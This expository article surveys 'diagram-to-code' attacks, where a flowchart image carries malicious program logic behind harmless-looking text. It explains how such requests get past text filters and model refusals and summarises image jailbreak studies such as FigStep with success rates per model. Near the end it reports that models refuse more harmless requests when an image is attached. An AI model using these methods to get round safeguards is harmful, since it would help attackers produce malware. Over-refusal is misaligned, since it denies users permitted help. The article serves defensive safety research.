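# Diagram-to-code attacks: malicious program logic in images given to code-generating models

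## How models turn diagrams into code and where requests are checked

A diagram-to-code attack is a request for malicious code in which an image carries the program logic and the accompanying text looks harmless. Malicious code is code whose function is to harm a system or its users, such as malware. The attack relies on diagram-to-code generation, in which a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) reads a flowchart or software design drawing and writes the program it specifies. Most people use this ability to save typing.

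Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2026) report in *An Online Reference-Free Evaluation Framework for Flowchart Image-to-Code Generation* that document-processing systems increasingly rely on vision-language models to convert flowchart images into Mermaid, a text notation from which software draws diagrams. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) count 150 systems that turn pictures of software into code in *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering*. Many build web pages and app screens from screenshots. A smaller group starts from engineering diagrams, which already contain much of the structure a developer would otherwise write by hand.

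### From picture to program

A language model represents each token, a short piece of text, as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A picture has no tokens, so an image encoder usually cuts it into small patches and turns each patch into a vector. The encoder's attention layers mix information between patches, so the vector for an arrowhead also reflects the boxes around it. A small network, often called a projector, then converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model receives the image and text vectors as one sequence and continues it with code, one token at a time. Each new token depends on the picture, the written request and the code so far.

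Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond NL2Code*, write this as a function. Ordinary code generation takes a text T and returns a program C. The visual version takes an image I as well:

$$C = M(I, T)$$

where M is the vision-language model. The formula leaves open how the specification divides between I and T. A user can describe the whole task in words and attach a picture as an illustration. A user can also write "turn this into Python" and leave everything of substance to the image. Both are normal requests, and developers make the second kind whenever they photograph a whiteboard.

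Some systems, as Zhang and colleagues describe, first recover an explicit structure from the picture, such as the control flow of a flowchart, and write the program from that. Others give the model an edge map, a version of the image that shows only outlines, which raises accuracy on boxes and connections without further training. Both methods address the encoder's loss of detail. No later stage can recover a detail the encoder loses, and a thin line or a two-letter label in a diagram can determine what the program does.

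### Flowcharts, UML diagrams and pseudocode

A flowchart uses boxes for the steps of a procedure, diamonds for decisions and arrows for the order. UML, the Unified Modeling Language, is a standard set of diagram types for software design. A UML class diagram shows the parts of a program and how they relate, while activity and sequence diagrams show what happens in which order. Pseudocode describes a program in everyday language, without the strict grammar of a programming language. A model receives it as an image when someone photographs or draws it.

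These forms overlap. *Flow2Code* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses three kinds of flowchart: code flowcharts, whose boxes hold program statements; UML flowcharts; and pseudocode flowcharts, whose boxes hold plain English sentences.

A harmless example shows where the logic of such a drawing sits. Take a flowchart that adds up the even numbers in a list. It sets a total to 0, takes the first number and arrives at a diamond with the question "Is it even?" The arrow marked "yes" leads to a box that adds the number to the total. The arrow marked "no" goes around that box. Both paths lead back to the next number, and when the list runs out the program prints the total. In Python, with the list 3, 4, 8, that gives:

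```python
total = 0
for n in [3, 4, 8]:
    if n % 2 == 0:
        total = total + n
print(total)
```

The program prints 12. If the model swaps the two labels at the diamond but reads everything else correctly, the program instead adds odd numbers and skips even ones.

| Number | Even? | Total, branches as drawn | Total, branches swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | yes | 4 | 3 |
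| 8 | yes | 12 | 3 |

The faulty program has no syntax error, runs to the end and prints 3, so it looks broken only to someone who knows what the answer should have been. The correct drawing and one with its branches swapped contain the same words. They differ only in which arrow carries which label, so the words alone do not determine the program.

It is easy to make this mistake without noticing. To produce their pseudocode flowcharts, He and colleagues had a model, GPT-4o, reword the statement in each box as a sentence. They illustrate the step with the condition "b ?", which becomes an instruction to check whether b equals zero. In Python or C, a bare b counts as true when it is *not* zero. Unless "yes" and "no" trade places as well, the rewording reverses the branch. (A second model and human reviewers checked the conversions for this sort of slip.)

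Arrows appear to be the harder part of a diagram for models to read. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) tested a set of vision-language models with questions about diagrams, and all of them scored near chance on the direction of arrows. The study also trained probes, small classifiers that test whether a piece of information is present in a model's internal vectors. For flowcharts, the probes could detect arrow direction in the middle layers of the language model but not in the last one, so the encoder had not simply missed the arrows. One possible explanation discussed in the study is that training data rarely describes in words which way an arrow points.

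### How well models do the task

That result seems at odds with the scores on whole programs, which are often high and come from benchmarks that run the generated code. *CODE-VISION* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a flowchart, runs the resulting program on a set of inputs and compares each output with the known answer. A program fails if any output is wrong. The algorithm problems have 100 test cases each, and the others have eight or nine on average.

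The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs is correct. To estimate it, a tester has the model write n programs for a problem, counts the c correct ones and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn at random from the n are all wrong. A model's pass@k score on a benchmark is the average of pass@k over all the problems. If 3 of 10 programs are correct, pass@1 is 30%, while pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The gap matters for security because someone who can run the programs can keep asking until one works.

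Flow2Code, another benchmark, covers 15 programming languages. *Multilingual Multimodal Software Developer for Code Generation* (Chai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the M2Eval benchmark, which covers ten languages and includes UML diagrams of program design as well as flowcharts.

| Benchmark | Source | Size | Best average pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Vision | Wang and colleagues | 438 problems | 91.3% (GPT-4o) |
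| Flow2Code | He and colleagues | 5,622 programs, 16,866 flowcharts | 80.48% on code flowcharts (Gemini 2.0) |
| M2Eval | Chai and colleagues | 300 problems built on 30 diagrams | 49.7% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4o did far worse on M2Eval than on Code-Vision, so the kind of diagram matters a lot. The problems in M2Eval require whole classes and design patterns, which are standard ways of organizing larger programs, and all models did relatively poorly on the patterns. But M2Eval has only 30 distinct diagrams, so a single problem changes the score for one language by more than three points. Of the three kinds of flowchart in Flow2Code, pseudocode flowcharts were the hardest and code flowcharts the easiest, which is not surprising since the boxes of a code flowchart already contain the statements.

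Models have to use the picture on these benchmarks because the designers deliberately kept the essential logic out of the text. On Code-Vision's algorithm problems, GPT-4o solved 24.8% from the written description alone and 87.9% once it had the flowchart. On M2Eval, two strong text-only coding models that received no diagrams solved none of the problems. A model can therefore produce working code even when the picture carries nearly the whole specification of the program.

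Wang and colleagues also compared each flowchart with its Mermaid source, a faithful text transcription that keeps the order and the branches. Weaker models did much better with the text. On easy problems, the smaller Llama 3.2 model scored 8.9% with the picture and 28.9% with the text. The format made little difference for GPT-4o. It scored slightly higher with the picture on easy and medium problems and 3.5 points lower on hard ones, a difference of one problem out of 29.

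Models that barely read arrows may do so well partly because they recognise the task. Many of these flowcharts depict well-known exercises, and the words in the boxes often make it clear which one. In one case that Wang and colleagues examined, the flowchart showed a recursive method, in which a function calls itself, but the larger Llama 3.2 model returned a correct program that used a different method. It had evidently recognised the problem and supplied its own solution. If the procedure were unfamiliar, a model would have to rely on the arrows. The errors are also consistent with this explanation. When the proprietary models failed on Code-Vision, their programs mostly ran but gave wrong results, as in the example with the swapped branches. Open models more often produced code that did not run.

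In *Exploring the Potential of Program Flowcharts on Code Generation Using Multimodal LLMs*, Toi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much a flowchart helps when the model already has the full problem in words. They tested only the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, using problems from AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site. Adding a flowchart raised average accuracy from 74.93% to 85.11%. The gain was 4 to 10 percentage points on the two easier difficulty levels and about 13 on the two harder ones.

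Toi and colleagues generated the flowcharts from the solution code, which they acknowledge may leak the answer, and they told the model in the instructions that the image was an example of a solution. These gains are therefore weak evidence that sketching a plan helps a programmer, but better evidence that a model can extract a solution from an image. The model did better when the flowchart showed more detail. Accuracy was 71.93% with only the outermost layer, slightly worse than with no flowchart, and 83.13% with two more levels of nested steps.

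All three benchmarks use diagrams that were derived from correct code or its solutions by software or a language model, then reviewed by hand. The diagrams are therefore tidy, complete and legible. Models could well score lower on photographs of whiteboards, which lack these qualities. GPT-4o ranked first in Code-Vision, but it also wrote the Mermaid source for the flowcharts, which may have helped it.

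However, all of these scores come from older models, so they are best treated as a minimum for what current models can do with a clean diagram. Code-Vision and Flow2Code tested models from 2024, M2Eval tested none newer than the first half of 2025, and the study by Toi and colleagues appeared in 2026 but used a two-year-old model. Even in 2024, the ability was not confined to the largest companies. On Flow2Code's code flowcharts, the open model Qwen2-VL-72B scored 70.35%, against 75.43% for GPT-4o.

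### Four places to stop a request

A request for malicious code can be stopped at four points: a check on the input, the model's own refusal, a check on the output, and limits on what the code may do when it runs. Each depends on different information, and putting the request in an image does not affect all four in the same way.

An input check is a filter or classifier that examines what the user sent before the model does any work, and blocks it or lets it through. A text check is an input check that reads only the written part of the request. For the even-numbers flowchart, it would receive a sentence such as "write this program in Python" and nothing about numbers, totals or branches. An input check can also cover the image, either with a classifier that takes images directly or by transcribing the image first. Software that extracts only the words from an image does not fully check it,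 because it returns the same words whichever way the branches run.

Refusal is when a model declines a request because it judges the request harmful, as developers train it to do. The model that writes the code also receives the diagram, so in principle it can assess the whole request, but its judgement depends on how well it interprets the diagram. A model that misreads a diagram and returns a useless program has not refused the request. A tester who counts only harmful programs that work would wrongly attribute that failure to safety training.

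An output check examines the generated code before the user receives it. Whether the user typed a paragraph or sent a drawing, the result is code, so the check can use the same methods that security teams already apply to code from any other source. However, the check cannot always determine from the code alone what someone intends to do with it.

Limits on execution protect the system that runs the code, without requiring anyone to judge the request. A sandbox, a closed environment for running programs, can block network access, keep a program away from most files, or require a person's approval before certain actions. These limits are most useful with coding agents, which are models that read and edit a software project and run tools in it. They do not stop a user from copying the code and running it on their own machine.

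Not every deployment has all four. A company that offers a model over the internet can check both its inputs and its outputs. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it privately can leave out those checks. The only remaining safeguard is then the model's own trained refusals, which further training can weaken.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. An image that gets past a text check has not yet jailbroken the model, which may still refuse. Bypassing the check and getting the model to comply are separate problems, and a fix for one may do nothing for the other.

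Researchers report the results of such tests as an attack success rate, the share of test inputs for which a judge rules that the model gave the harmful output:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{inputs for which the judge finds harmful output}}{\text{all test inputs}}$$

If the judge finds harmful output for 50 of 200 inputs, the rate is 25%. The judge may be a person, but it is often another language model. Unlike pass@k, this measure doesn't depend on running the program. A judge that only reads the code may therefore count a program with its branches swapped as a success, even though it wouldn't do what the diagram specifies.

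## What counts as a diagram-to-code attack

An attack success rate means little unless testers agree on which requests are attacks. A request is a diagram-to-code attack if it meets three conditions:

1. The image carries program logic that the text lacks.
2. The text alone would pass as harmless.
3. The output sought is working malicious code.

The even-numbers flowchart, sent with the words "write this program in Python", meets the first two conditions. Only the program's purpose separates this request from an attack. An attacker's request can therefore have the same form and wording as a developer's everyday request.

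### What drops out without each condition

If the text already describes the procedure, the request is an ordinary text request with an image attached, and a text check can examine the whole procedure. To find out whether the image carries the logic, a tester can remove it and see whether a model can still write the program. The images in M2Eval's harmless problems do carry the logic, since text-only models could not solve the problems without them.

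If the text names a harmful goal, a text check can stop the request whatever the picture shows. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, call this problem visual safety information leakage. They define it with a judge J that labels an input safe or unsafe. Leakage occurs when a text T and an image I are unsafe together and the judge reaches the same verdict from the text alone:

$$J(T, I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe}$$

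A diagram-to-code attack needs the two verdicts to differ:

$$J(T) = \text{safe}, \qquad J(T, I) = \text{unsafe}$$

Many tests of image safety have not met this requirement. Hu and colleagues ran a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 Vision, on four benchmarks. In SafeBench, it judged 54.80% of the text-image pairs harmful, and 54.40% were also judged harmful from their text alone. The gap was below one percentage point in all four benchmarks, so a model could have refused nearly all of these harmful requests without looking at the images.

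The wording of a benchmark request can still reveal whether a case is unsafe, even without the image. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) audited six benchmarks by having fourteen open models rate the requests without their images. On HoliSafe, the median model rated a random unsafe case as riskier than a random safe one 83% of the time (chance is 50%), which was about as good as with the image. HoliSafe pairs a safe and an unsafe request about the same image, so the difference between them has to be in the wording.

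Two of the six benchmarks avoid this by sending the same request once with a safe picture and once with an unsafe one. A tester of diagram-to-code attacks could do the same with "write this program in Python". But properties of the image files can also reveal which cases are unsafe. In MSSBench chat, one of the two benchmarks, the unsafe images tended to be larger, and a rule based only on image size labelled 82.3% of the cases correctly. Harmful flowcharts that have more boxes than the harmless ones would create a similar shortcut.

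Whether a text passes as harmless also depends on the check. A filter that searches for banned words lets through more than a classifier that evaluates the whole sentence, so a tester has to state which check the text passed.

The condition on the output excludes requests for knowledge, such as when a security analyst uploads a flowchart of known malware and asks what it does. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) separates requests for executable code from requests to describe or explain, because models appear to refuse the two differently. A single refusal rate covering both would hide any difference between them.

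Text requests for code can be hard to distinguish from requests for knowledge. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), five language models sorted requests into these two categories and disagreed about one that asked for a method of hiding what a program does. Two models, both described as coding models, classified it as a request for code, and the other three as a request for a description. Diagram requests are usually easier to classify because their text tends to name a programming language.

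Some outputs also fall between explanation and attack. *CyberDualEval* (2026) divides each of 430 security tasks into three phases. A model explains a software flaw, writes a proof of concept that shows the flaw is reachable, and then writes an exploit that uses the flaw for something like unauthorized access. The exploit clearly meets the condition and the explanation clearly does not. A proof of concept is harder to classify, and the label alone is not enough to go by, since public code repositories use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently.

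"Working" describes the program the user wants, whether or not the model produces it. If the model swaps two branches and returns a useless program, the attempt still counts as an attack, though a failed one. Roger Clarke similarly argues that a useful definition of malware must include software that does no harm because it cannot run on the device it reaches.

### Related attacks that use images

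In the simplest related attack, someone writes a harmful sentence into a picture, hoping to evade filters. Text-extraction software recovers the whole request, which an ordinary text filter can then check. Extracting and checking the text is not enough for a flowchart, because each box may be innocuous by itself.

Other attacks alter the image's pixels. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), a collection of image attacks and defences, describes methods that use a model's internal calculations to find pixel changes that push it towards harmful output. What the picture shows hardly matters, and the harmful request is usually in the text. These attacks exploit errors in the model's image processing, whereas a diagram-to-code attack needs the model to read the image correctly. Models that read diagrams more accurately are therefore more useful to an attacker.

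*OmniSafeBench-MM* has a separate group for attacks that divide a harmful intent between image and text, and diagram-to-code attacks fit best there. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, sort such inputs by whether each part is unsafe on its own. A harmless text can come with an unsafe image, or with an image that is harmful only when combined with the text.

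A flowchart of malicious code could go in either group. It shows no weapon or injury, so a reviewer who glances at it may well call it safe, while one who follows the arrows may not. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) covers the case where both parts look safe. Its instructions for preparing test cases include removing anything in the text that repeats the image. This rule is useful for diagrams too, because it keeps the two parts separate, as the first condition requires.

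### Visual exclusivity

The closest neighbour has a name from 2026. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Exclusivity Attacks*, distinguish images that merely wrap a harmful request from images that form its basis. They use "visual exclusivity" for harm that a model can produce only by reasoning over spatial and functional relations in an image, such as how the parts of a device fit together. Their definition also has three conditions. The text alone must be insufficient, even when reworded. A capable vision-language model must be able to reach the harmful goal with the image. And a text-only model must still fail when it receives a written description of the image:

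$$\mathbb{E}\left[S\left(M_{\text{text}}(q \oplus D_L(I))\right)\right] \approx 0$$

Here q is the written request, and D_L(I) is a description of the image I, or the words extracted from it, of at most L tokens. Zhang, Ge and colleagues set L at 512. The text-only model receives q and D_L(I) together. S is 1 if the model's answer achieves the harmful goal and 0 if not, so the formula requires the average of S to be close to zero.

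Many flowcharts would fail this last condition. The even-numbers flowchart fits into eight lines of Mermaid:

```
flowchart TD
    A[Set total to 0] --> B[Take the next number]
    B --> C{Is it even?}
    C -- yes --> D[Add it to the total]
    C -- no --> E{Any numbers left?}
    D --> E
    E -- yes --> B
    E -- no --> F[Print the total]
```

The diagram's Mermaid source is well under 512 tokens and contains every branch, so a model that has never seen the drawing can write the program from it. The Code-Vision results suggest that this holds for harder problems too, since GPT-4o did about as well with the Mermaid source as with the drawing.

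However, Zhang, Ge and colleagues also say that a schematic with written labels still qualifies if the goal depends on how the components relate and not just on the labels. A flowchart's meaning depends on such relations, so it would qualify under this remark but not under the formula. The difference comes from whether "text" means only the extracted words, which lose the arrows, or a faithful transcription, which keeps them. The 512-token limit also means, oddly, that a flowchart could qualify just because it is long.

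Visual exclusivity and diagram-to-code attacks are better treated as overlapping categories. Visual exclusivity covers a broader range of goals, including some that don't involve code. The 440 test cases that Zhang, Ge and colleagues assembled include floor plans, chemical formulas and medical images. But it covers a narrower range of images, since it excludes any picture that a short text can replace, while diagram-to-code attacks include such pictures. This distinction matters to defenders because a flowchart usually has a complete text version that a check could read, while a floor plan may not.

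| Attack | What the image contributes | What word extraction recovers | What a faithful transcription recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentence in a picture | The written request | The request | The request |
| Pixel changes | A disturbance of the encoder | Nothing relevant | Nothing relevant |
| Diagram-to-code attack | The program logic | The steps, often without order or branches | The logic |
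| Visual exclusivity | Spatial and functional relations | Labels at most | Too little to reach the goal |

### Screenshots, Mermaid text and stated aims

A screenshot of a complete malicious program belongs in the same category as harmful sentences written into pictures, even though it seems to meet all three conditions when the text beside it is harmless. The model only has to copy the program, which the user already has and which word extraction recovers almost as well. Zhang, Wu and colleagues draw a similar line in their survey of image-to-code systems. Testers judge text recognition by comparing the output text with the original string, but they judge image-to-code generation by running or rendering the program it produces.

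An image of malicious program logic counts as a diagram-to-code attack when the model has to do some of the programming. A picture of pseudocode counts because the model has to turn it into a real program. The code flowcharts that He and colleagues used also count. Their boxes contain finished statements, but the model has to follow the arrows to put them in order. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark, has a category that pairs a screenshot of malicious code with a harmless-looking request for a runnable version. Whether each case counts depends on how much of the program the screenshot leaves out.

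A diagram supplied as Mermaid text does not qualify, since there is no image. The logic is the same and a model may return the same program, but the text check receives all of it. The check may still miss the harm, for example if it looks for suspicious words and the diagram contains only plainly worded steps. That would be a weakness in the text check, unrelated to images.

The same diagram can easily move between code and image. *OmniDiagram* (2026), for instance, presents a model that generates diagram code, and its training renders that code as an image to check the result. The classification must therefore depend on what the checks and the model receive. If a user pastes Mermaid text and an application turns it into a picture before any check runs, the application has created the gap.

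If the prompt states the harmful aim, the request fails the second condition. Refusing it can still matter a great deal, because the picture may supply detail the model needs. But the refusal is weak evidence about how the model handles diagrams, since it may have been responding to one sentence in the prompt, as in the leakage that Hu and colleagues found. If the aim instead appears as a title inside the image, the request counts because the text prompt is still harmless, although extracting the words from the image would expose the aim. A tester who mixes titled and untitled diagrams would therefore be measuring two different things.

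### Dual-use code

The hardest cases to classify involve dual-use code, whose logic can serve both lawful and harmful ends, so whether it is "malicious" depends on intent or context. For example, a backup tool may encrypt files to protect them from strangers, while ransomware encrypts files so that its operator can demand money for their return. A flowchart of the encryption step can look the same in both cases.

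Security tools have struggled with this overlap in running software. In *RAPPER*, Alam, Sinha and colleagues (2020) built a ransomware detector that learns a processor's normal activity and raises an alarm when that activity changes. It classified both legitimate disk encryption programs they tried, TrueCrypt and VeraCrypt, as ransomware. They then added a comparison with the recorded behaviour of a known disk encryption program, which distinguished VeraCrypt from the ransomware they tested. But the comparison doesn't help when ransomware uses a disk encryption program to encrypt the data, so RAPPER suspends the program and asks the user whether they started it.

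*Crypto-Ransomware and Their Defenses* (2023) gives a more hopeful result. It compared ransomware with six ordinary file operations, including compression and encryption, in the archive program 7zip. None of the six scored above 1 out of 18 on a scale for system calls typical of ransomware. The study concludes that closer inspection can distinguish ransomware from harmless programs, though it warns that ransomware could evolve to imitate them. This evidence comes from a full record of running programs' calls to the operating system, and a flowchart with a box that says "encrypt the file" offers nothing comparable.

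The written request may not help much either. *BlueCodeAgent* (2025), which presents a defensive agent for code-generating models, includes a case study about a short request for a file-protection program with a password. On one reading in the case study, the request is benign because it concerns secure encryption. Under the agent's own rules, the combination of encryption and a password is a sign of malice, and so is the lack of a stated reason. Those rules would also make an ordinary archive program look suspicious, and developers rarely explain why they want a feature.

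Whether a program counts as malware can depend on people's intentions and authorization as well as on what the program does. One definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers software intended to perform an "unauthorized process" that damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. A malware lecture from the University of Edinburgh includes remote access tools and password crackers as examples of legitimate programs that can be unsafe in the wrong hands. Whether using them violates a security policy depends partly on who runs them.

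Kramer and Bradfield (2010), in *A General Definition of Malware*, try to do without intention, which they consider impossible to observe in general. They define harm by its effect: a program does harm if it causes a system to behave differently from how it should. In their notation, a program s directly damages a correct system s′ if

$$\text{correct}(s') \quad \text{and not} \quad \text{correct}(s(s'))$$

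where s(s′) is the system after s has acted on it. The encryption program illustrates how this works. On the computer of someone who wants encrypted backups, the files end up as they should. On the computer of someone who never asked for it, the same program makes the files unreadable to their owner, and the system is no longer correct. The program s is identical in both cases, but the specification of correct behaviour is different. Kramer and Bradfield accept that someone has to supply that specification.

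The two approaches disagree about whether malice matters, but under either one, a flowchart of file encryption is not enough to tell whether the program is an attack. One requires knowing who authorized the program, and the other requires knowing what the affected system is supposed to do. If the diagram omits this information, even a model that reads every arrow correctly cannot classify the program from the image alone.

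Many diagrams contain more than the logic that malicious and legitimate programs share. A diagram that also shows a demand for payment is very likely malicious. When the purpose remains unclear, labelling the diagram "ambiguous" is more accurate than forcing a choice between benign and malicious. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), a study of written security requests, uses 50 benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk requests. Its ambiguous class covers both dual-use capabilities and unclear authorization. A diagram test that labelled every dual-use case malicious would count some legitimate help as a successful attack.

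### The user as attacker or victim

In a diagram-to-code attack, the user wants the malicious code and chooses both the image and the text. The people at risk are usually others. Indirect prompt injection is a different danger, in which a third party plants instructions in material, such as an image, that a user with an ordinary task gives the model. It is mainly a concern with coding agents.

A developer who asks a model to implement a colleague's or client's flowchart without fully understanding it falls between these two cases. The image and text could be identical to an attacker's, but the developer does not meet the third condition because they are not seeking malicious code. The person who drew the flowchart may meet it.

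A model that recognises what a malicious diagram specifies can respond appropriately to both unwitting developers and attackers by explaining what the program would do and declining to write it. The explanation helps a developer who didn't know the program was malicious, while withholding the code hinders an attacker who did.

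## Why a diagram may pass when the same request in text is refused

A model can decline a malicious diagram in this way only if it recognises what the diagram specifies, and it may be less likely to do so than with a written request. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A text check does not see what is in the image.
2. Refusal that a model learned from text transfers only partly to images.
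3. Logic described step by step shows fewer signs of harm than a named request or finished code.
4. The model can still rebuild the program from the diagram.

The premises concern different stages of a request. An attack succeeds if the request passes the input check, the model complies and the resulting program works. Leaving output checks aside, the chance of all three is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{passes}) \times P(\text{complies} \mid \text{passes}) \times P(\text{works} \mid \text{complies})$$

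Suppose, using invented numbers, that a written request passes the check half the time, the model complies with 20% of what passes, and 90% of the resulting programs work. The attack then succeeds 9% of the time. If a diagram always passes, the model complies 40% of the time, and 60% of the programs work, the attack succeeds 24% of the time. But if the model reads diagrams so badly that only 20% of the programs work, the success rate drops to 8%, which is lower than for the written request even though the check and the model's refusals are both less effective against the diagram.

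### What a text check misses

That a text check does not see the image is true by definition. It matters only where an operator relies on such a check.

An operator can extract the words from each image and pass them to the existing filter. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FigStep* on images of harmful requests written out as text. The extraction software recognised the text in about 89% of the images, but Llama 2, used as a classifier, labelled only 40% of the extracted requests harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30%. Most of the failures therefore came after the text had been extracted. Both classifiers are now old, and current ones may do better.

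The same study tested the pictures on GPT-4V and GPT-4o, two commercial models that Gong and colleagues say already had text-reading tools. Using pictures instead of plain text still raised the attack success rate from 18% to 34% on GPT-4V and from 28% to 48% on GPT-4o.

The pictures in *FigStep* contained the whole request, so a flowchart would probably be harder for such a filter to catch. If an operator gives the filter a faithful transcription of every image, the first premise mostly no longer holds, but the filter still has to detect harm in plainly worded steps.

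### Whether refusal carries over to images

Developers build most vision-language models by taking a language model that has already had safety training and training it further to work with an image encoder. This further training lets the model use the encoder's vectors for a picture of a dog to talk about dogs, but it does not ensure that a harmful request in a picture will trigger the refusals the model learned from text.

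Gong and colleagues provided early evidence of a gap between text and images. They put 500 harmful questions on ten topics to six open models, both as plain text and as pictures of text with a harmless-looking prompt. They tried the picture version of each question five times and counted it as a success if human judges found any of the replies harmful. The average success rate was 44.8% for plain text and 82.5% for pictures.

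CogVLM's results exaggerate the difference. It scored only 8.2% on plain text, largely because it kept replying that the image contained no information, which is not a refusal. Without CogVLM, the averages are 52.1% and 81.6%, which is still a large gap.

Wording alone does not explain why an image may pass when text is refused. In a smaller test with 50 questions, Gong and colleagues sent all the words of the attack as text, including those from the picture. The attack succeeded 60% of the time on LLaVA and 30% on MiniGPT-4, compared with 92% and 90% when the harmful words were in the picture.

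Gong and colleagues also compared the models' internal vectors for harmful and harmless questions. In MiniGPT-4, the two kinds of question formed separate groups when given as text but overlapped when given as images. They concluded that visual embeddings, the vectors a model derives from an image, match the language model's vectors in meaning but lack its safety alignment. However, their plot compresses the vectors to two dimensions, so groups that overlap in the plot may still differ in the full vectors.

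These results are for models from 2023 and 2024, and newer training may have closed the gap. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) reran the FigStep method on six more recent models, using requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. It succeeded in 3.8% of cases on GPT-5.2 and 49.1% on Qwen3-VL-235B. These rates can't be compared exactly with the original 82.5% because the questions and judges were different, but the attack now fails most of the time on four of the six models.

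Azulay and colleagues also tested four newer ways of conveying a harmful request through images. They compared each with a text version that disguised the request by similar means, which tests the effect of the image better than a comparison with plain requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro has no text result for one of the four methods, which leaves 23 comparisons. The image version had the higher success rate in 11 and the text version in 12.

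| Model | Success rate of FigStep | Comparisons in which the image did better |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9% | 2 of 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1% | 1 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.1% | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.8% | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.1% | 2 of 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.3% | 3 of 4 |

All these results take the best of up to five attempts. Some differences between image methods and their text versions are under one percentage point, while others are large and go in opposite directions. On Claude Haiku 4.5, one image method succeeded 40.9% of the time, compared with 10.7% for its text version, while another succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 39.6% for its text version. On GPT-5.2, no image method succeeded more than 14.4% of the time.

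Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text does not automatically generalise to harmful intent in images. Their results support this, since some models were much weaker against certain images than against the matching text. The results don't show that images generally get past refusals more easily, because the effect depends on the model and on how the image conveys the request.

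### What in an image sets off a refusal

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain this variation. The researchers tested ten models, combining different kinds of image with different kinds of written request. When the text was harmful, five of the models refused more than 90% of the time, whatever the image showed and even when there was no image.

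In another condition, the text neutrally asked for the steps to carry out the activity in the picture, a request similar to "write this program in Python". All ten models refused more often when the picture contained the harmful request as written words than when it showed a harmful scene. Refusal rates ranged from 61% to 100% for written words and from 10% to 93% for scenes. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 89.2% of the requests with written words and 57.8% of those with scenes.

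Li and colleagues suggest that words a model reads in an image activate the same refusal mechanism as ordinary text. They searched the models for this mechanism and found small groups of neurons, 88 per model on average, that drive the refusal of harmful text. Setting these neurons to their average activity on safe requests lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points. The same search using images found at most nine neurons in any model, and switching them off had no consistent effect.

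A flowchart falls between written words and a scene. If one of its boxes names a harmful act, a recent model may well refuse it as it would refuse the same words in text. If the boxes contain only plain steps and the harm comes from their order, the words contain little that would trigger the text mechanism. This is an inference, since Li and colleagues did not test diagrams.

### Refusal directions learned from text

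The weak response to harmful scenes does not mean that the models hold no usable information about them. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, looked for this information using a refusal direction, which is a direction in the space of a model's internal vectors that corresponds to declining. To find it, they took the average vector for harmful text requests that the model refused and subtracted the average for harmless ones that it accepted:

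$$d = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{accepted}}$$

They then strengthened each vector's component along d while the model captioned safe and unsafe images. In the great majority of layers, this made the three models they examined refuse more unsafe images than safe ones. A direction derived entirely from text could therefore help distinguish harmful images from harmless ones.

However, image vectors generally pointed towards refusal, whether or not the image was safe. At one layer of Gemma 3, strengthening the refusal direction caused the model to refuse 96.4% of safe inputs. D'Incà and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the average vector for randomly coloured images, which have no subject but share the features common to all images. With this correction and some adjustments to where and how strongly they intervened, Qwen3-VL refused 78.5% of unsafe images, up from 14.2% without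 intervention, and 2.2% of safe ones, up from 0.1%.

Xiao and colleagues found much the same with inputs whose risk comes from combining an image with text. They collected cases that Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B had failed to refuse, then steered the models with directions derived from harmful text. Many of these directions substantially increased the models' tendency to refuse, and those from certain layers affected risky inputs more than benign ones.

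These two studies are evidence against a strong version of the second premise, that safety training on text is irrelevant to images. The models appear to have a signal they could use but often fail to act on, which operators may or may not be able to use as a defence. The studies are weaker evidence of how often models fail. D'Incà and colleagues measured whether models would caption unsafe images, but captioning a violent picture may be legitimate. Xiao and colleagues selected only cases where the model had already failed.

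### When an image makes a model more cautious

An image can also increase refusal. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent models the same written requests with and without a blank picture attached. The picture was always the same, so it contained no information about any particular request.

| Model | Refusal of neutral requests, without → with blank image | Refusal of harmless requests that sound harmful, without → with blank image |
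|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% |

The blank image also reduced the attack success rate on harmful requests by 5 to 18 percentage points. A simple line drawing, which looks more like a flowchart, increased refusals of the harmless requests on the same three models that the blank image affected. On these models, attaching a picture to a suspicious request makes refusal more likely, the opposite of what the second premise implies.

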